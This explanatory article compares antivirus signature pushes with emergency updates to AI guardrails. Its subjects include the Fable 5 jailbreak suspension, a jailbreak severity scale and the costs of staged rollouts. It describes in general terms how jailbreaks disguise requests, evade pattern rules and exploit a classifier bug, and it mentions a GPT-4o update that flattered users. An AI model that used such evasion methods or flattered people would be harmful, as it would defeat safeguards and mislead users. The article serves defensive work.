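# Emergency updates to AI guardrails: lessons from antivirus signature pushes

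## What is being updated, and how far the comparison holds

Antivirus products and AI chat services both rely on filters that people have to keep updating. When an antivirus vendor learns of new malicious software, it sends customers a detection update, which is new data that changes what the product flags without replacing the program itself. The classic kind is the signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file. When an AI developer learns of a new jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its guardrails), it changes the guardrails, which are the mechanisms around the model that block, reroute or limit requests and answers. Both kinds of change go out in a hurry to many people, and both can do damage by blocking harmless things.

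Security vendors have been pushing emergency updates for decades longer than AI developers, and have had some serious accidents, most notably in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines. AI developers are newer to the problem but already under considerable pressure. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, a report of one jailbreak led to US export controls and the suspension of the company's newest models for everyone. Whether the vendors' experience is useful to AI developers depends on what each side is changing.

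### Engine and detection update

An antivirus product has two parts: an engine and a list of things to look for. The engine is the program that reads detection updates and acts on them. It can run unchanged for weeks or months, while the list goes out of date in hours. Microsoft releases detection updates for its Defender product several times a day and new versions of the engine once a month. It now calls the detection updates "security intelligence updates" (the older names were signature and definition updates).

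CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives the most detailed public account of the division. CrowdStrike installs a program, the sensor, on each customer's machine. The sensor's code contains templates, each with a set of blank fields for one kind of suspicious activity. When a new attack technique appears, CrowdStrike's engineers fill in the fields with the values to look for, without programming. A validator in the cloud checks the completed template, and the company then sends it to the sensors in a small data file. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that an interpreter on the machine reads the file and uses regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) to compare its contents with activity on the machine. Depending on the customer's settings, the sensor then records the activity, raises an alarm or stops it.

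Until July 2024, CrowdStrike released code and data files very differently. New sensor code went through automated and manual tests, then to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Data files had to pass the validator, and then went to all customers in one session. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives that the company issued ten to twelve of these updates a day in this way. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that the updates had neither a phased release nor the quality checks that code received.

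One reason for the fast route is that nobody can put an update through weeks of testing and also issue updates ten times a day. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* acknowledges this for Defender's daily updates. Microsoft instead keeps them out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can bring down the whole machine. It also releases them in stages, though faster ones. The other reason is the belief that the content is data rather than code. CrowdStrike's review states that it is configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That is true, but less reassuring than it sounds, because the data determines what the code does next and can send the engine down a path that no test has exercised.

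### A guardrail in the same terms

Most guardrails rely on a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that judges whether a request or answer is harmful and triggers a block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of them that Anthropic built. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token (a word or piece of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once this estimate exceeds a threshold set by the developer. Both classifiers learn from synthetic examples, which a language model writes to fit a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbid purifying restricted chemicals.

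Running a strong classifier on everything takes a lot of compute, so developers now tend to put a lighter one in front. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a light check to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious conversations to a second stage that needs more compute. In one version, about a tenth of conversations reached that stage. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, describes a similar arrangement at Google DeepMind, where the light check passes on about 8% of traffic. After a block, the user may get a refusal or a fallback, in which the system sends the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5's blocked biology requests go to Claude Opus 5 and its blocked cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8.

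In antivirus terms, the engine is the software that runs the classifier and enforces its verdict. The detection content is everything that shapes the verdict: the written rules, the threshold and the classifier's trained weights. Of these, written rules are most like a signature when the guardrail reads them with each request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a downloadable classifier that works this way, and reports that an internal counterpart lets the company change its policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. A conventional classifier learns the policy indirectly from thousands of labeled examples, so new rules require new examples and another round of training. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the work took several weeks when the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier in the summer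 of 2026. Retraining may be worth the wait, since OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform one that reasons from the written policy.

CrowdStrike ships its own machine-learning models by the slow route, as part of the sensor release. A retrained safety classifier is more like those models than like the data files, which is a reason to be wary of treating its update as a signature push.

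### Two kinds of error and one threshold

A false positive is something harmless that the guardrail flags or blocks, and a false negative is something harmful that it lets through. In an invented example, a classifier scores ten requests between 0 and 1. Eight are harmless, and six of those score 0.30 or less. The other two harmless requests are a novelist's question about a poisoning, which scores 0.55, and a pharmacist's question about lethal doses, which scores 0.75. One of the two harmful requests scores 0.95, and the other scores 0.60 because its author has disguised it.

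With the threshold at 0.80, the classifier blocks only the request at 0.95, which gives no false positives and one false negative. At 0.50, it catches both harmful requests but also blocks the novelist and the pharmacist. No threshold classifies all ten requests correctly, because the pharmacist scores higher than the disguised request. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the developer has to improve the classifier so that the scores themselves change.

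A developer may lower the threshold further than the known harmful requests require, in case the next one is harder to recognize. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that a developer chooses to block so that fewer harmful ones pass. In the example, lowering the threshold to 0.25 would create a safety margin by blocking harmless requests that score 0.30. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger margin than any earlier model and said that users would find it frustrating. These blocks are deliberate, but they are still false positives, and Anthropic counts them as such.

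Overly cautious guardrails can block a large share of ordinary use. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. For a later version, they tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives, such as an increase of half a percentage point on a public collection of multi-turn chatbot conversations. That version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about nineteen of them. The improvement is only partly due to the thresholds, because the researchers also enlarged the list of permitted content and the training data. The comparison also somewhat overstates the improvement, because the later version guarded only against chemical weapons. With the prototype's wider rules, the improved method had a false positive rate of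 about 1.74%. By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had a system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

Even a small false positive rate can block many harmless conversations. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and wrongly blocks 0.10% of the harmless ones. A new jailbreak is used in 1,000 attempts a day, and the present guardrail misses all of them. The service therefore makes about 10,000 false positives and 1,000 false negatives a day. A new classifier would stop all 1,000 attempts but raise the false positive rate to 0.11%, blocking about 1,000 more harmless conversations a day, or one for each attempt stopped. These counts alone can't determine whether the change is worthwhile, because that also depends on what the jailbreak provides. The tradeoff might be excellent if the jailbreak gives real help with a weapon, and poor if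 it gives only what any search engine would.

### What the two cases share

Both kinds of defender face attackers who study the defense and change their methods. Meyers's written testimony describes attackers responding to better detection by relying more on techniques that evade it. Cunningham and colleagues observe the same of jailbreaks, and their results support this. They found two families of attack that could get past the 2025 classifiers and designed a replacement to resist them. Expert testers with automated tools still found universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a domain, against an intermediate version of the new system.

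Delay is risky against an adversary like this. Meyers warned that customers who postpone CrowdStrike's updates go without the latest threat intelligence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a rapid-response program that works around the clock on newly reported jailbreaks, and Anthropic has committed to start deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class as soon as it confirms the severity.

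It is easier to justify rushing a change that seems harmless. Meyers told The Record that CrowdStrike had not treated content updates as code because they were "strictly configuration information". The company has treated them as code since the crash, which he did not believe was the industry standard. There is less evidence for AI. OpenAI recommends policies read at run time partly because developers can revise them easily, and it is a fair guess that a change that feels like editing a document will get less testing than a new model would. Yet adding one sentence to such a policy can alter the verdict on every conversation the service handles.

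### Where the comparison fails

A hosted guardrail usually runs on the developer's own servers, so if the developer restores the previous classifier there, it applies to every user's next request. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but that did nothing for machines that had already crashed, which technicians at first had to repair by hand. The contrast is not always this sharp. Microsoft says it can mitigate problems with Defender's daily updates through the cloud in minutes, and even a hosted guardrail may run in several places. Anthropic's new biology classifier reached the company's own services on August 6, 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow.

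A guardrail inside client software or a downloadable model lacks this advantage. Anyone may download, modify and run gpt-oss-safeguard, and OpenAI can publish a better version but cannot recall existing copies. An antivirus engine, by contrast, regularly checks for updates from its vendor.

Damage from a bad guardrail change is also harder to see. The number of CrowdStrike sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the company could tell how many machines were missing. Wrongly blocked conversations leave no such gap. For developers who have not set up a fallback, Anthropic's programming interface answers a blocked request with status 200, the standard web code for success, plus a stop reason. In the Claude apps, the user by default sees a notice and gets an answer from the weaker model. Blocks and fallbacks are easy to count, but a person or another model has to judge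 the conversations to find out how many were mistakes. Antivirus products also make quiet mistakes, such as quarantining an obscure but innocent program, but their worst mistakes are hard to miss.

A bad signature flags only the files that match its pattern, and the vendor can withdraw that one pattern. Retraining a classifier can change its decisions on any input. Some of those changes may be "negative flips", the term researchers use for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) illustrates the term with image classifiers. An average error rate can hide many negative flips. The invented service could install a retrained classifier, keep its false positive rate at exactly 0.10%, and still block 5,000 harmless conversations a day that the old one allowed, as long as it also allowed 5,000 harmless conversations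 that the old one blocked.

It is also hard to know in advance who they will be. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studied language models that replace older versions and found no universal signal that predicts which samples will regress. Errors also shifted in June 2026, when an Anthropic classifier retrained against one reported jailbreak stopped that technique over 99% of the time but flagged more routine coding and debugging. Modern antivirus can have the same problem, since much of it also uses machine learning. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a toy example of two updates with the same net change in accuracy, one with a single negative flip in ten samples and the other with three. AI guardrails therefore differ here from signatures more than from antivirus as a whole.

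Finally, attackers can test a new guardrail as soon as it reaches any ring (a group of users or machines that receives a change at the same stage of its release), because they only need an account in that ring. Malware writers can also test their work, by installing the antivirus product on their own machine, but they must still get the malware onto a victim's machine. Attackers who get past a guardrail in a test need no further step, because they already have the harmful answer.

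There are only rough estimates of how much testing an attacker needs. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it drew substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Paid testers found thirteen such attacks in 695,000 queries against the older classifiers, or about one per 53,000. Against the replacement, they found two in 226,000, or one per 113,000. That many queries would be laborious to type by hand but easy to send with a script. On a hosted service, they cost money and leave records. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, expressly to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. An attacker who downloads a guardrail, however, can run the same queries offline, where the developer never sees them.

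## Deciding how fast to act

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak has to decide how much to test a fix before releasing it. Antivirus vendors faced the same decision in the early 2000s, when computer worms pushed them to act quickly. Worms copy themselves from machine to machine over a network, often without anyone opening a file.

### What fast worms taught the vendors

In July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines, and the number of infections doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, was more than a hundred times faster. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their shorter account, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), gives an initial doubling time of 8.5 seconds. The whole worm fitted into one network packet,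 and an infected machine could send copies without waiting for replies. Slammer carried no destructive payload, but its traffic alone overloaded networks, put cash machines out of service and led airlines to cancel flights.

Administrators reacted quickly, and many sites were blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour. By then the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so blocking its traffic eased the load on networks but did not limit the spread. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond to such a worm in time and that defenses had to become automatic. Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public, and machines with the patch were safe.

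The administrators were also lucky that Slammer used a port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that few people needed. They could block it and lose almost no legitimate traffic. The researchers thought that if the worm had used the port for web traffic, filtering could have done more harm than the worm.

Other outbreaks left more time, so a vendor's speed could make a difference. The testing group AV-Test timed 23 antivirus programs during four outbreaks in early 2004. It checked the vendors' servers every five minutes and measured the time from the first sighting of each virus anywhere in the world to the first working public update. The averages, which Datamation published, ran from 6 hours 51 minutes for Kaspersky to 29 hours 45 minutes for one version of InoculateIT. McAfee and Symantec both took more than 26 hours. Some averages understate how long vendors took to issue updates,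 because AV-Test entered a time of zero when a product recognized a virus without one. Update schedules explain part of the difference. Many large vendors issued regular updates only once or twice a week, while Kaspersky had started to post them every three hours. AV-Test repeated the exercise for 16 worm outbreaks in 2005, and most products were starting to do better, according to an account that Shkesters (2005) posted to a security mailing list.

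When Kaspersky rushed out a signature for the Santy worm in December 2004, checking and issuing it took twice as long as analyzing the worm and writing the signature. According to InformationWeek's *Antivirus Vendors Struggle To Keep Up With Attacks* (2005), a sample reached the company's laboratory at 5:07 p.m. An analyst understood it well enough by 5:14 to start on a signature, and finished at 5:18. The laboratory then tested the signature on about 30 computers with various operating systems to make sure it would do no damage, and the company issued it at 5:40.

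Someone has to find a jailbreak, and other people have to hear of it before they can use it, whereas a worm like Slammer copies itself. A prompt on a popular forum might spread within hours, but that is still much slower than Slammer. A technique known only to the researchers who reported it may not be spreading at all, in which case the developer has time to test a fix. How fast to act therefore depends on facts about the particular jailbreak, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about those facts.

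### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied.

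Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

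On June 12, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to do so and no earlier warning. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without government approval. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

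An administration official told Axios that the government acted because another company's claim of a jailbreak had raised national security fears and Anthropic had declined to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had hardened its own security apparatus, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*). Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Asked why only Anthropic's models were affected, officials pointed to capability, and one said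 that no other model on the market had gone beyond the level of Mythos (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

A further reason may have been a suspicion, reported in Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that a group linked to China had gained access. Semafor could not establish how the White House knew, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised this with the company. A jailbreak that hostile actors already have is far more urgent than one described only in a private report.

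Anthropic's main defense was that the technique gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, its own older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one exploit demonstration. The company believed the researchers had got into the safety margin but not past it.

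Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but several outsiders reached it too. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the research, said in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that the researchers had used a laborious manual process to obtain scripts for testing patches, which she considered ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter against the restrictions. Its signatories argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the suspension hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They also asked that developers get "appropriate time" to remediate (Defense One, 2026). Other critics objected to the procedure. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on advanced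 AI might sometimes be justified but wanted clear rules and consistent standards. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was "on very shaky legal ground".

Those who knew the report had good reason to think it minor. They knew less about what else the technique might unlock for more determined people, and officials had to act before anyone had settled that. This is roughly why the blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked, despite concluding that there had been no jailbreak. On this view, a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference at first, and others can examine its claims afterward. The argument's weakness is that this examination may take a while. Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by June 14, but the talks reached an impasse two days later.

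Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported technique, working closely with the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extremely strong. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic said it would work to reduce the extra false positives the new classifier caused in everyday coding.

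Kaspersky could write a signature in four minutes. Even a willing developer could hardly have gathered examples, retrained a classifier and tested it in 90 minutes, so unless Anthropic had a quicker remedy, an order to fix the model or withdraw it was in practice an order to withdraw it. Withdrawal works at once, but it also blocks every harmless conversation, which is a false positive rate of 100%. Shutting down the invented service for a day would stop 1,000 uses of the jailbreak and about 10 million harmless conversations, or 10,000 for each use of the jailbreak. That could still be right for a jailbreak that was about to cause a catastrophe, but it is very hard to defend for one that reproduces what Haiku 4.5 can do.

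### Grading a jailbreak

Neither side could cite an agreed measure of severity because the industry had none. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), each several times more serious than the one below.

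An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find the level. Two of the axes concern what an attacker gains. "Capability gain" is how much more the jailbroken model can do than existing tools. It scores 4, the maximum, if the output matches or greatly speeds up the work of experts and could have severe consequences. The score is lower if only some of the output works and the attacker needs expertise to tell which. "Breadth" is the number of different targets or kinds of attack the technique works for, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

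The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. "Ease of weaponization" is high if someone who knows the technique can turn it into a working attack with little effort or prompting skill. "Discoverability" is high if the technique is easy to find. A public technique gets the top score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0. IT Brief New Zealand mentions an intermediate case, in which testers could find the technique with a standard effort.

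One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find this flaw. The assessor scores capability gain first. The flaw is well known and every scanner detects it, so an attacker gains nothing and the score is 0. Under the draft's rules, a zero on this axis ends the assessment at CJS-0, even if the prompt is all over the internet and works the first time. The same jailbreak would have been more severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find Log4Shell. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic gives a rating of CJS-4, at the far end of the scale, to an example in which a public prompt disables a model's safety behavior across many offensive tasks.

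The calculated level is a minimum, so nobody may lower it. An assessor may raise it if the scores seem to understate the danger, for instance because the model has revealed a serious new flaw in common software, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. This rule makes it harder for a developer to justify avoiding an expensive response, but the four scores also depend on judgment, and the developer may assign them itself.

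Of the four axes, capability gain affects the result most, because a zero there overrides everything else. Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 also rested on this axis. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the finding would have scored 0 or close to it. Officials would presumably have scored it higher. With the scale, the two sides could at least have limited their argument to that score and tested it by running the same tasks on other models.

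The moving baseline also has a drawback: as widely available models improve, the same dangerous output scores lower, even though it does just as much harm. The lower score makes sense when deciding whether one developer should rush out a fix, because blocking the output in one model achieves little if a dozen others supply it. But it is a poor guide to whether the models as a group have become too dangerous. Jassy had raised that wider question when he told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him.

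*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of axes: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous its output is, how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and its "depth", meaning whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out alone. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from different companies, so the developer would no longer do the scoring. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities.

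A severity level is useful only if it changes what the developer does next. Anthropic promises immediate preliminary mitigations only for the worst class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. The promise sets no limit on the time taken to confirm the severity, and people can keep using the jailbreak in the meantime, so Anthropic has also set up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For less severe cases, the developer still has to weigh the harm of waiting against the risk of a bad change.

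### The cost of delay

Suppose that engineers at the invented service, with its 10 million conversations and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, have a new guardrail that stops every attempt. They could push it to everyone at once, or release it to 1% of users for an hour, then to 10% for an hour, then to 50% for an hour, and then to everyone.

During the first hour of the staged release, 99% of users still have the old guardrail. In the second hour 90% do, and in the third 50%. This is equivalent to leaving every user on the old guardrail for 0.99 + 0.90 + 0.50 = 2.39 hours. At about 42 attempts an hour, roughly 100 more attempts succeed than with an instant push.

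Staging also partly protects the service against its own mistakes. If a new guardrail wrongly blocks a further 5% of conversations, and engineers need an hour to notice and roll back to the last version known to work, an instant push wrongly blocks about 20,800 of the roughly 417,000 conversations the service handles in that hour. If the change has reached only the canary, the first and smallest ring, the number is about 210, so staging avoids some 20,600 wrongful blocks. If one urgent change in twenty is this faulty, staging avoids an average of about 1,030 wrongful blocks per change. It also allows 100 successful attacks, so it is worthwhile unless one missed attack does more harm than about ten wrongful blocks.

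In general terms, let *a* be the number of attempts per hour and *c* the number of conversations per hour. Stage *i* lasts *tᵢ* hours and covers a share *sᵢ* of users. A change is faulty with probability *q*, a faulty change wrongly blocks an extra share *b* of conversations, and the engineers need *d* hours to detect and reverse it. Then:

- extra successful attempts = *a* × Σ *tᵢ*(1 − *sᵢ*)
- wrongful blocks avoided = *q* × *b* × *c* × *d* × (1 − *s₁*)

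Dividing the second figure by the first gives the break-even number of wrongful blocks per missed attack. An instant push is the better choice if one missed attack is worse than that many wrongful blocks.

The formula assumes that the canary runs long enough for the fault to show up. It also assumes that attempts arrive at a steady rate and are spread evenly across the rings. It slightly overstates the disadvantage of staging, because it counts the full 2.39 hours even for faulty changes, which the engineers would withdraw after the first hour. The table shows the effect of varying one assumption at a time, again with invented figures.

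| Assumption | Extra successful attempts | Wrongful blocks avoided | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 1,030 | 10 |
| Attackers always find an account with the old guardrail | 125 | 1,030 | 8 |
| Attempts double every hour | 290 | 1,030 | 3.6 |
| Only one change in 200 is faulty | 100 | 103 | 1 |
| One hour at 1%, then everyone | 41 | 1,030 | 25 |

Delay does much more harm when a jailbreak is spreading, even if it spreads far more slowly than Slammer did. Better testing also favors speed, because there is less reason to stage a change that is unlikely to be faulty. The last row suggests that the 10% and 50% stages add most of the harm from delay. They are worth having only if some faults go unnoticed at 1%, which the formula doesn't account for.

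Spotting faults sooner and shortening every stage to match reduces the harm from both plans, but the break-even point stays at ten. If the engineers can spot a fault in ten minutes rather than an hour, they can cut each stage to ten minutes, and staging then lets only about 17 extra attempts succeed. But they would also catch a fault in an instant push six times sooner, so staging would prevent only a sixth as many wrongful blocks as before.

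For many jailbreaks, ten wrongful blocks may be a reasonable number to accept for stopping one attempt, or even a high one, since most attempts come to nothing. That changes if a successful attempt has even a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Suppose one in 100,000 successful attempts leads to a disaster as bad as 10 million wrongful blocks. Each one is then as bad, on average, as 100 wrongful blocks. The staged release lets through about 100 attempts, with an expected harm equal to 10,000 wrongful blocks, to avoid 1,030. An instant push is clearly better, even though one time in twenty it will wrongly block more than 20,000 conversations. For a disaster of this size, an instant push is better than staging once the chance per attempt exceeds about one in a million.

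No one can estimate such a chance accurately, especially in the first hours after a report comes in. A severity threshold is a crude substitute, but it lets a developer decide in advance which jailbreaks justify skipping the rollout stages. Skipping them is harder to justify if a retrained classifier might miss harmful requests that the old one caught, because an instant push would expose the whole service to those requests at once.

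## Choosing what to change

To fix a jailbreak, engineers first have to find out which part of the guardrail failed. During tests of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, one tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, so retraining it would not have fixed the error.

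When the classifier itself is at fault, it may have missed a harmful request because the request was disguised, or because it never learned that the subject was forbidden. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for a guardrail made by the Chinese security company Sangfor. A new written rule can cover a missing subject, but it does little against a disguise if the rules already forbid the underlying request.

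### Six kinds of change

The table lists the main options from quickest to slowest. The times are rough and leave out testing and release.

| Change | Time needed | What it affects | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a feature or tool | Minutes | Everyone who uses the feature | Large but predictable | Switch it back on |
| Lower a blocking threshold | Minutes | Everything with a similar score | Predictable from recorded scores | Restore the old number |
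| Add a pattern rule | Minutes to hours | Text that matches the pattern | Usually small for a narrow pattern | Delete the rule |
| Edit a classifier's prompt or policy | Minutes to hours | Whatever the new wording describes, and perhaps more | Hard to predict | Restore the old text |
| Retrain the classifier | A day to several weeks | Requests like the new training examples, and perhaps others | Hard to predict | Restore the old version |
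| Retrain the main model | Weeks to months | Potentially every answer | Hardest to predict | Restore the old model and lose any other improvements |

Switching off a feature can stop a jailbreak even if nobody understands it yet. Engineers can count a feature's users, so they know how much harmless use they will stop. The suspension of Fable 5 switched off an entire model. A developer can also block a single subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

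If the service has recorded the scores of past conversations, engineers can work out in advance how many of them a lower threshold would have blocked. But a threshold is a single number, so they can't lower it for the jailbreak alone, and lowering it is especially likely to block harmless requests on subjects the classifier handles badly. Before Sangfor retrained its guardrail on requests for help with gambling, the guardrail caught only 43% of the harmful ones in a test by Ming and colleagues and wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones. A lower threshold would probably have raised that 18%.

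A pattern rule is the closest thing to an antivirus signature. Engineers can write it to target a particular phrase, run it over old conversations to see what else it matches, and delete it without changing anything else. But attackers can often get around it by rewording the prompt.

Engineers can edit a policy by describing in plain words what they want to block, and a classifier such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can apply the change without retraining. But the new wording may also change older verdicts. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a suitably strict test, in which the company gave the classifier several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if it was right under every one. An edit may also reach less traffic than engineers expect because, according to TechInformed, compute and delay can limit constant use of such a classifier.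 If a lighter check decides which conversations reach the classifier, the new policy never applies to a jailbreak that gets past that check.

Retraining a classifier takes longer, but engineers can train it on thousands of examples of what to block and what to allow. Sangfor's automated process takes 16 to 24 hours, while Anthropic spent several weeks on its biology classifier. If the new version is bad, engineers can restore the old one. Sangfor trains every version from the same base model rather than from the previous version, so errors from a faulty round don't carry over into the next.

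Retraining the main model is the slowest and least precise option. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining takes so much time and money that a model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Retraining can also change the model's behavior in every conversation. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, unintentionally led it to flatter users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later.

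Safety training may also stop fewer attacks than a classifier would. Sharma and colleagues tried a sample of their testers' prompts on several versions of a model. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time without safety training, 14% with it, and 0.5% once the researchers added their two classifiers.

### Narrow signatures and broad heuristics

Antivirus analysts have always had to decide how closely a signature should fit the malware sample they are analyzing. The narrowest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. It almost never flags anything harmless, but changing a single byte produces a different hash, so malware authors can evade it in seconds. A signature that matches a distinctive stretch of code still works after small edits elsewhere in the file, but fails once the author rewrites that stretch.

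A heuristic is a broader rule that flags suspicious features or behavior instead of a known file. For example, a heuristic might flag any program that encrypts hundreds of documents in a minute, as ransomware does before demanding payment. This rule can catch ransomware that no analyst has seen before, but it can also flag a backup program, which may encrypt as many documents for a good reason.

With only one sample, an analyst can't easily tell which features the attack needs and which are accidental. A rule that depends on the accidental ones is easy to evade, because the attacker can change them without breaking the attack. If the analyst drops too many features from the rule, those that remain may be common in harmless files. More samples help because they show which features stay the same across versions.

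Jailbreaks are in some ways easier to vary than malware, since anyone can reword a prompt and the result doesn't have to run as a program. But not every rewording works, and heavily disguising a prompt can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74% right when they asked plainly. With two jailbreaks, it got 49% and 32%. The large gap between the jailbreak scores is worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

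### Learning from one example

A defender who has only one jailbreak can try to generate more. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) called this "jailbreak proliferation" and built a benchmark to test it. For each of six published jailbreak strategies, they gave every defense a few successful examples. A language model then wrote about 1,000 imitations per strategy, applying the same technique to other harmful requests.

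The researchers measured how often new attacks succeeded against three language models, each behind a classifier that screened incoming prompts. Some attacks used the strategies in the examples, and others used variants that the defenses had not seen. The researchers also counted refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared five methods:

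- Regex: a language model writes text patterns for the known attacks, and the system blocks any prompt that matches one. The researchers rejected patterns that matched known harmless prompts or took too long to run.
- Guard fine-tuning: the developer retrains the screening classifier on the attacks, their imitations and harmless prompts.
- Embedding: software turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical model separates attacks from harmless prompts.
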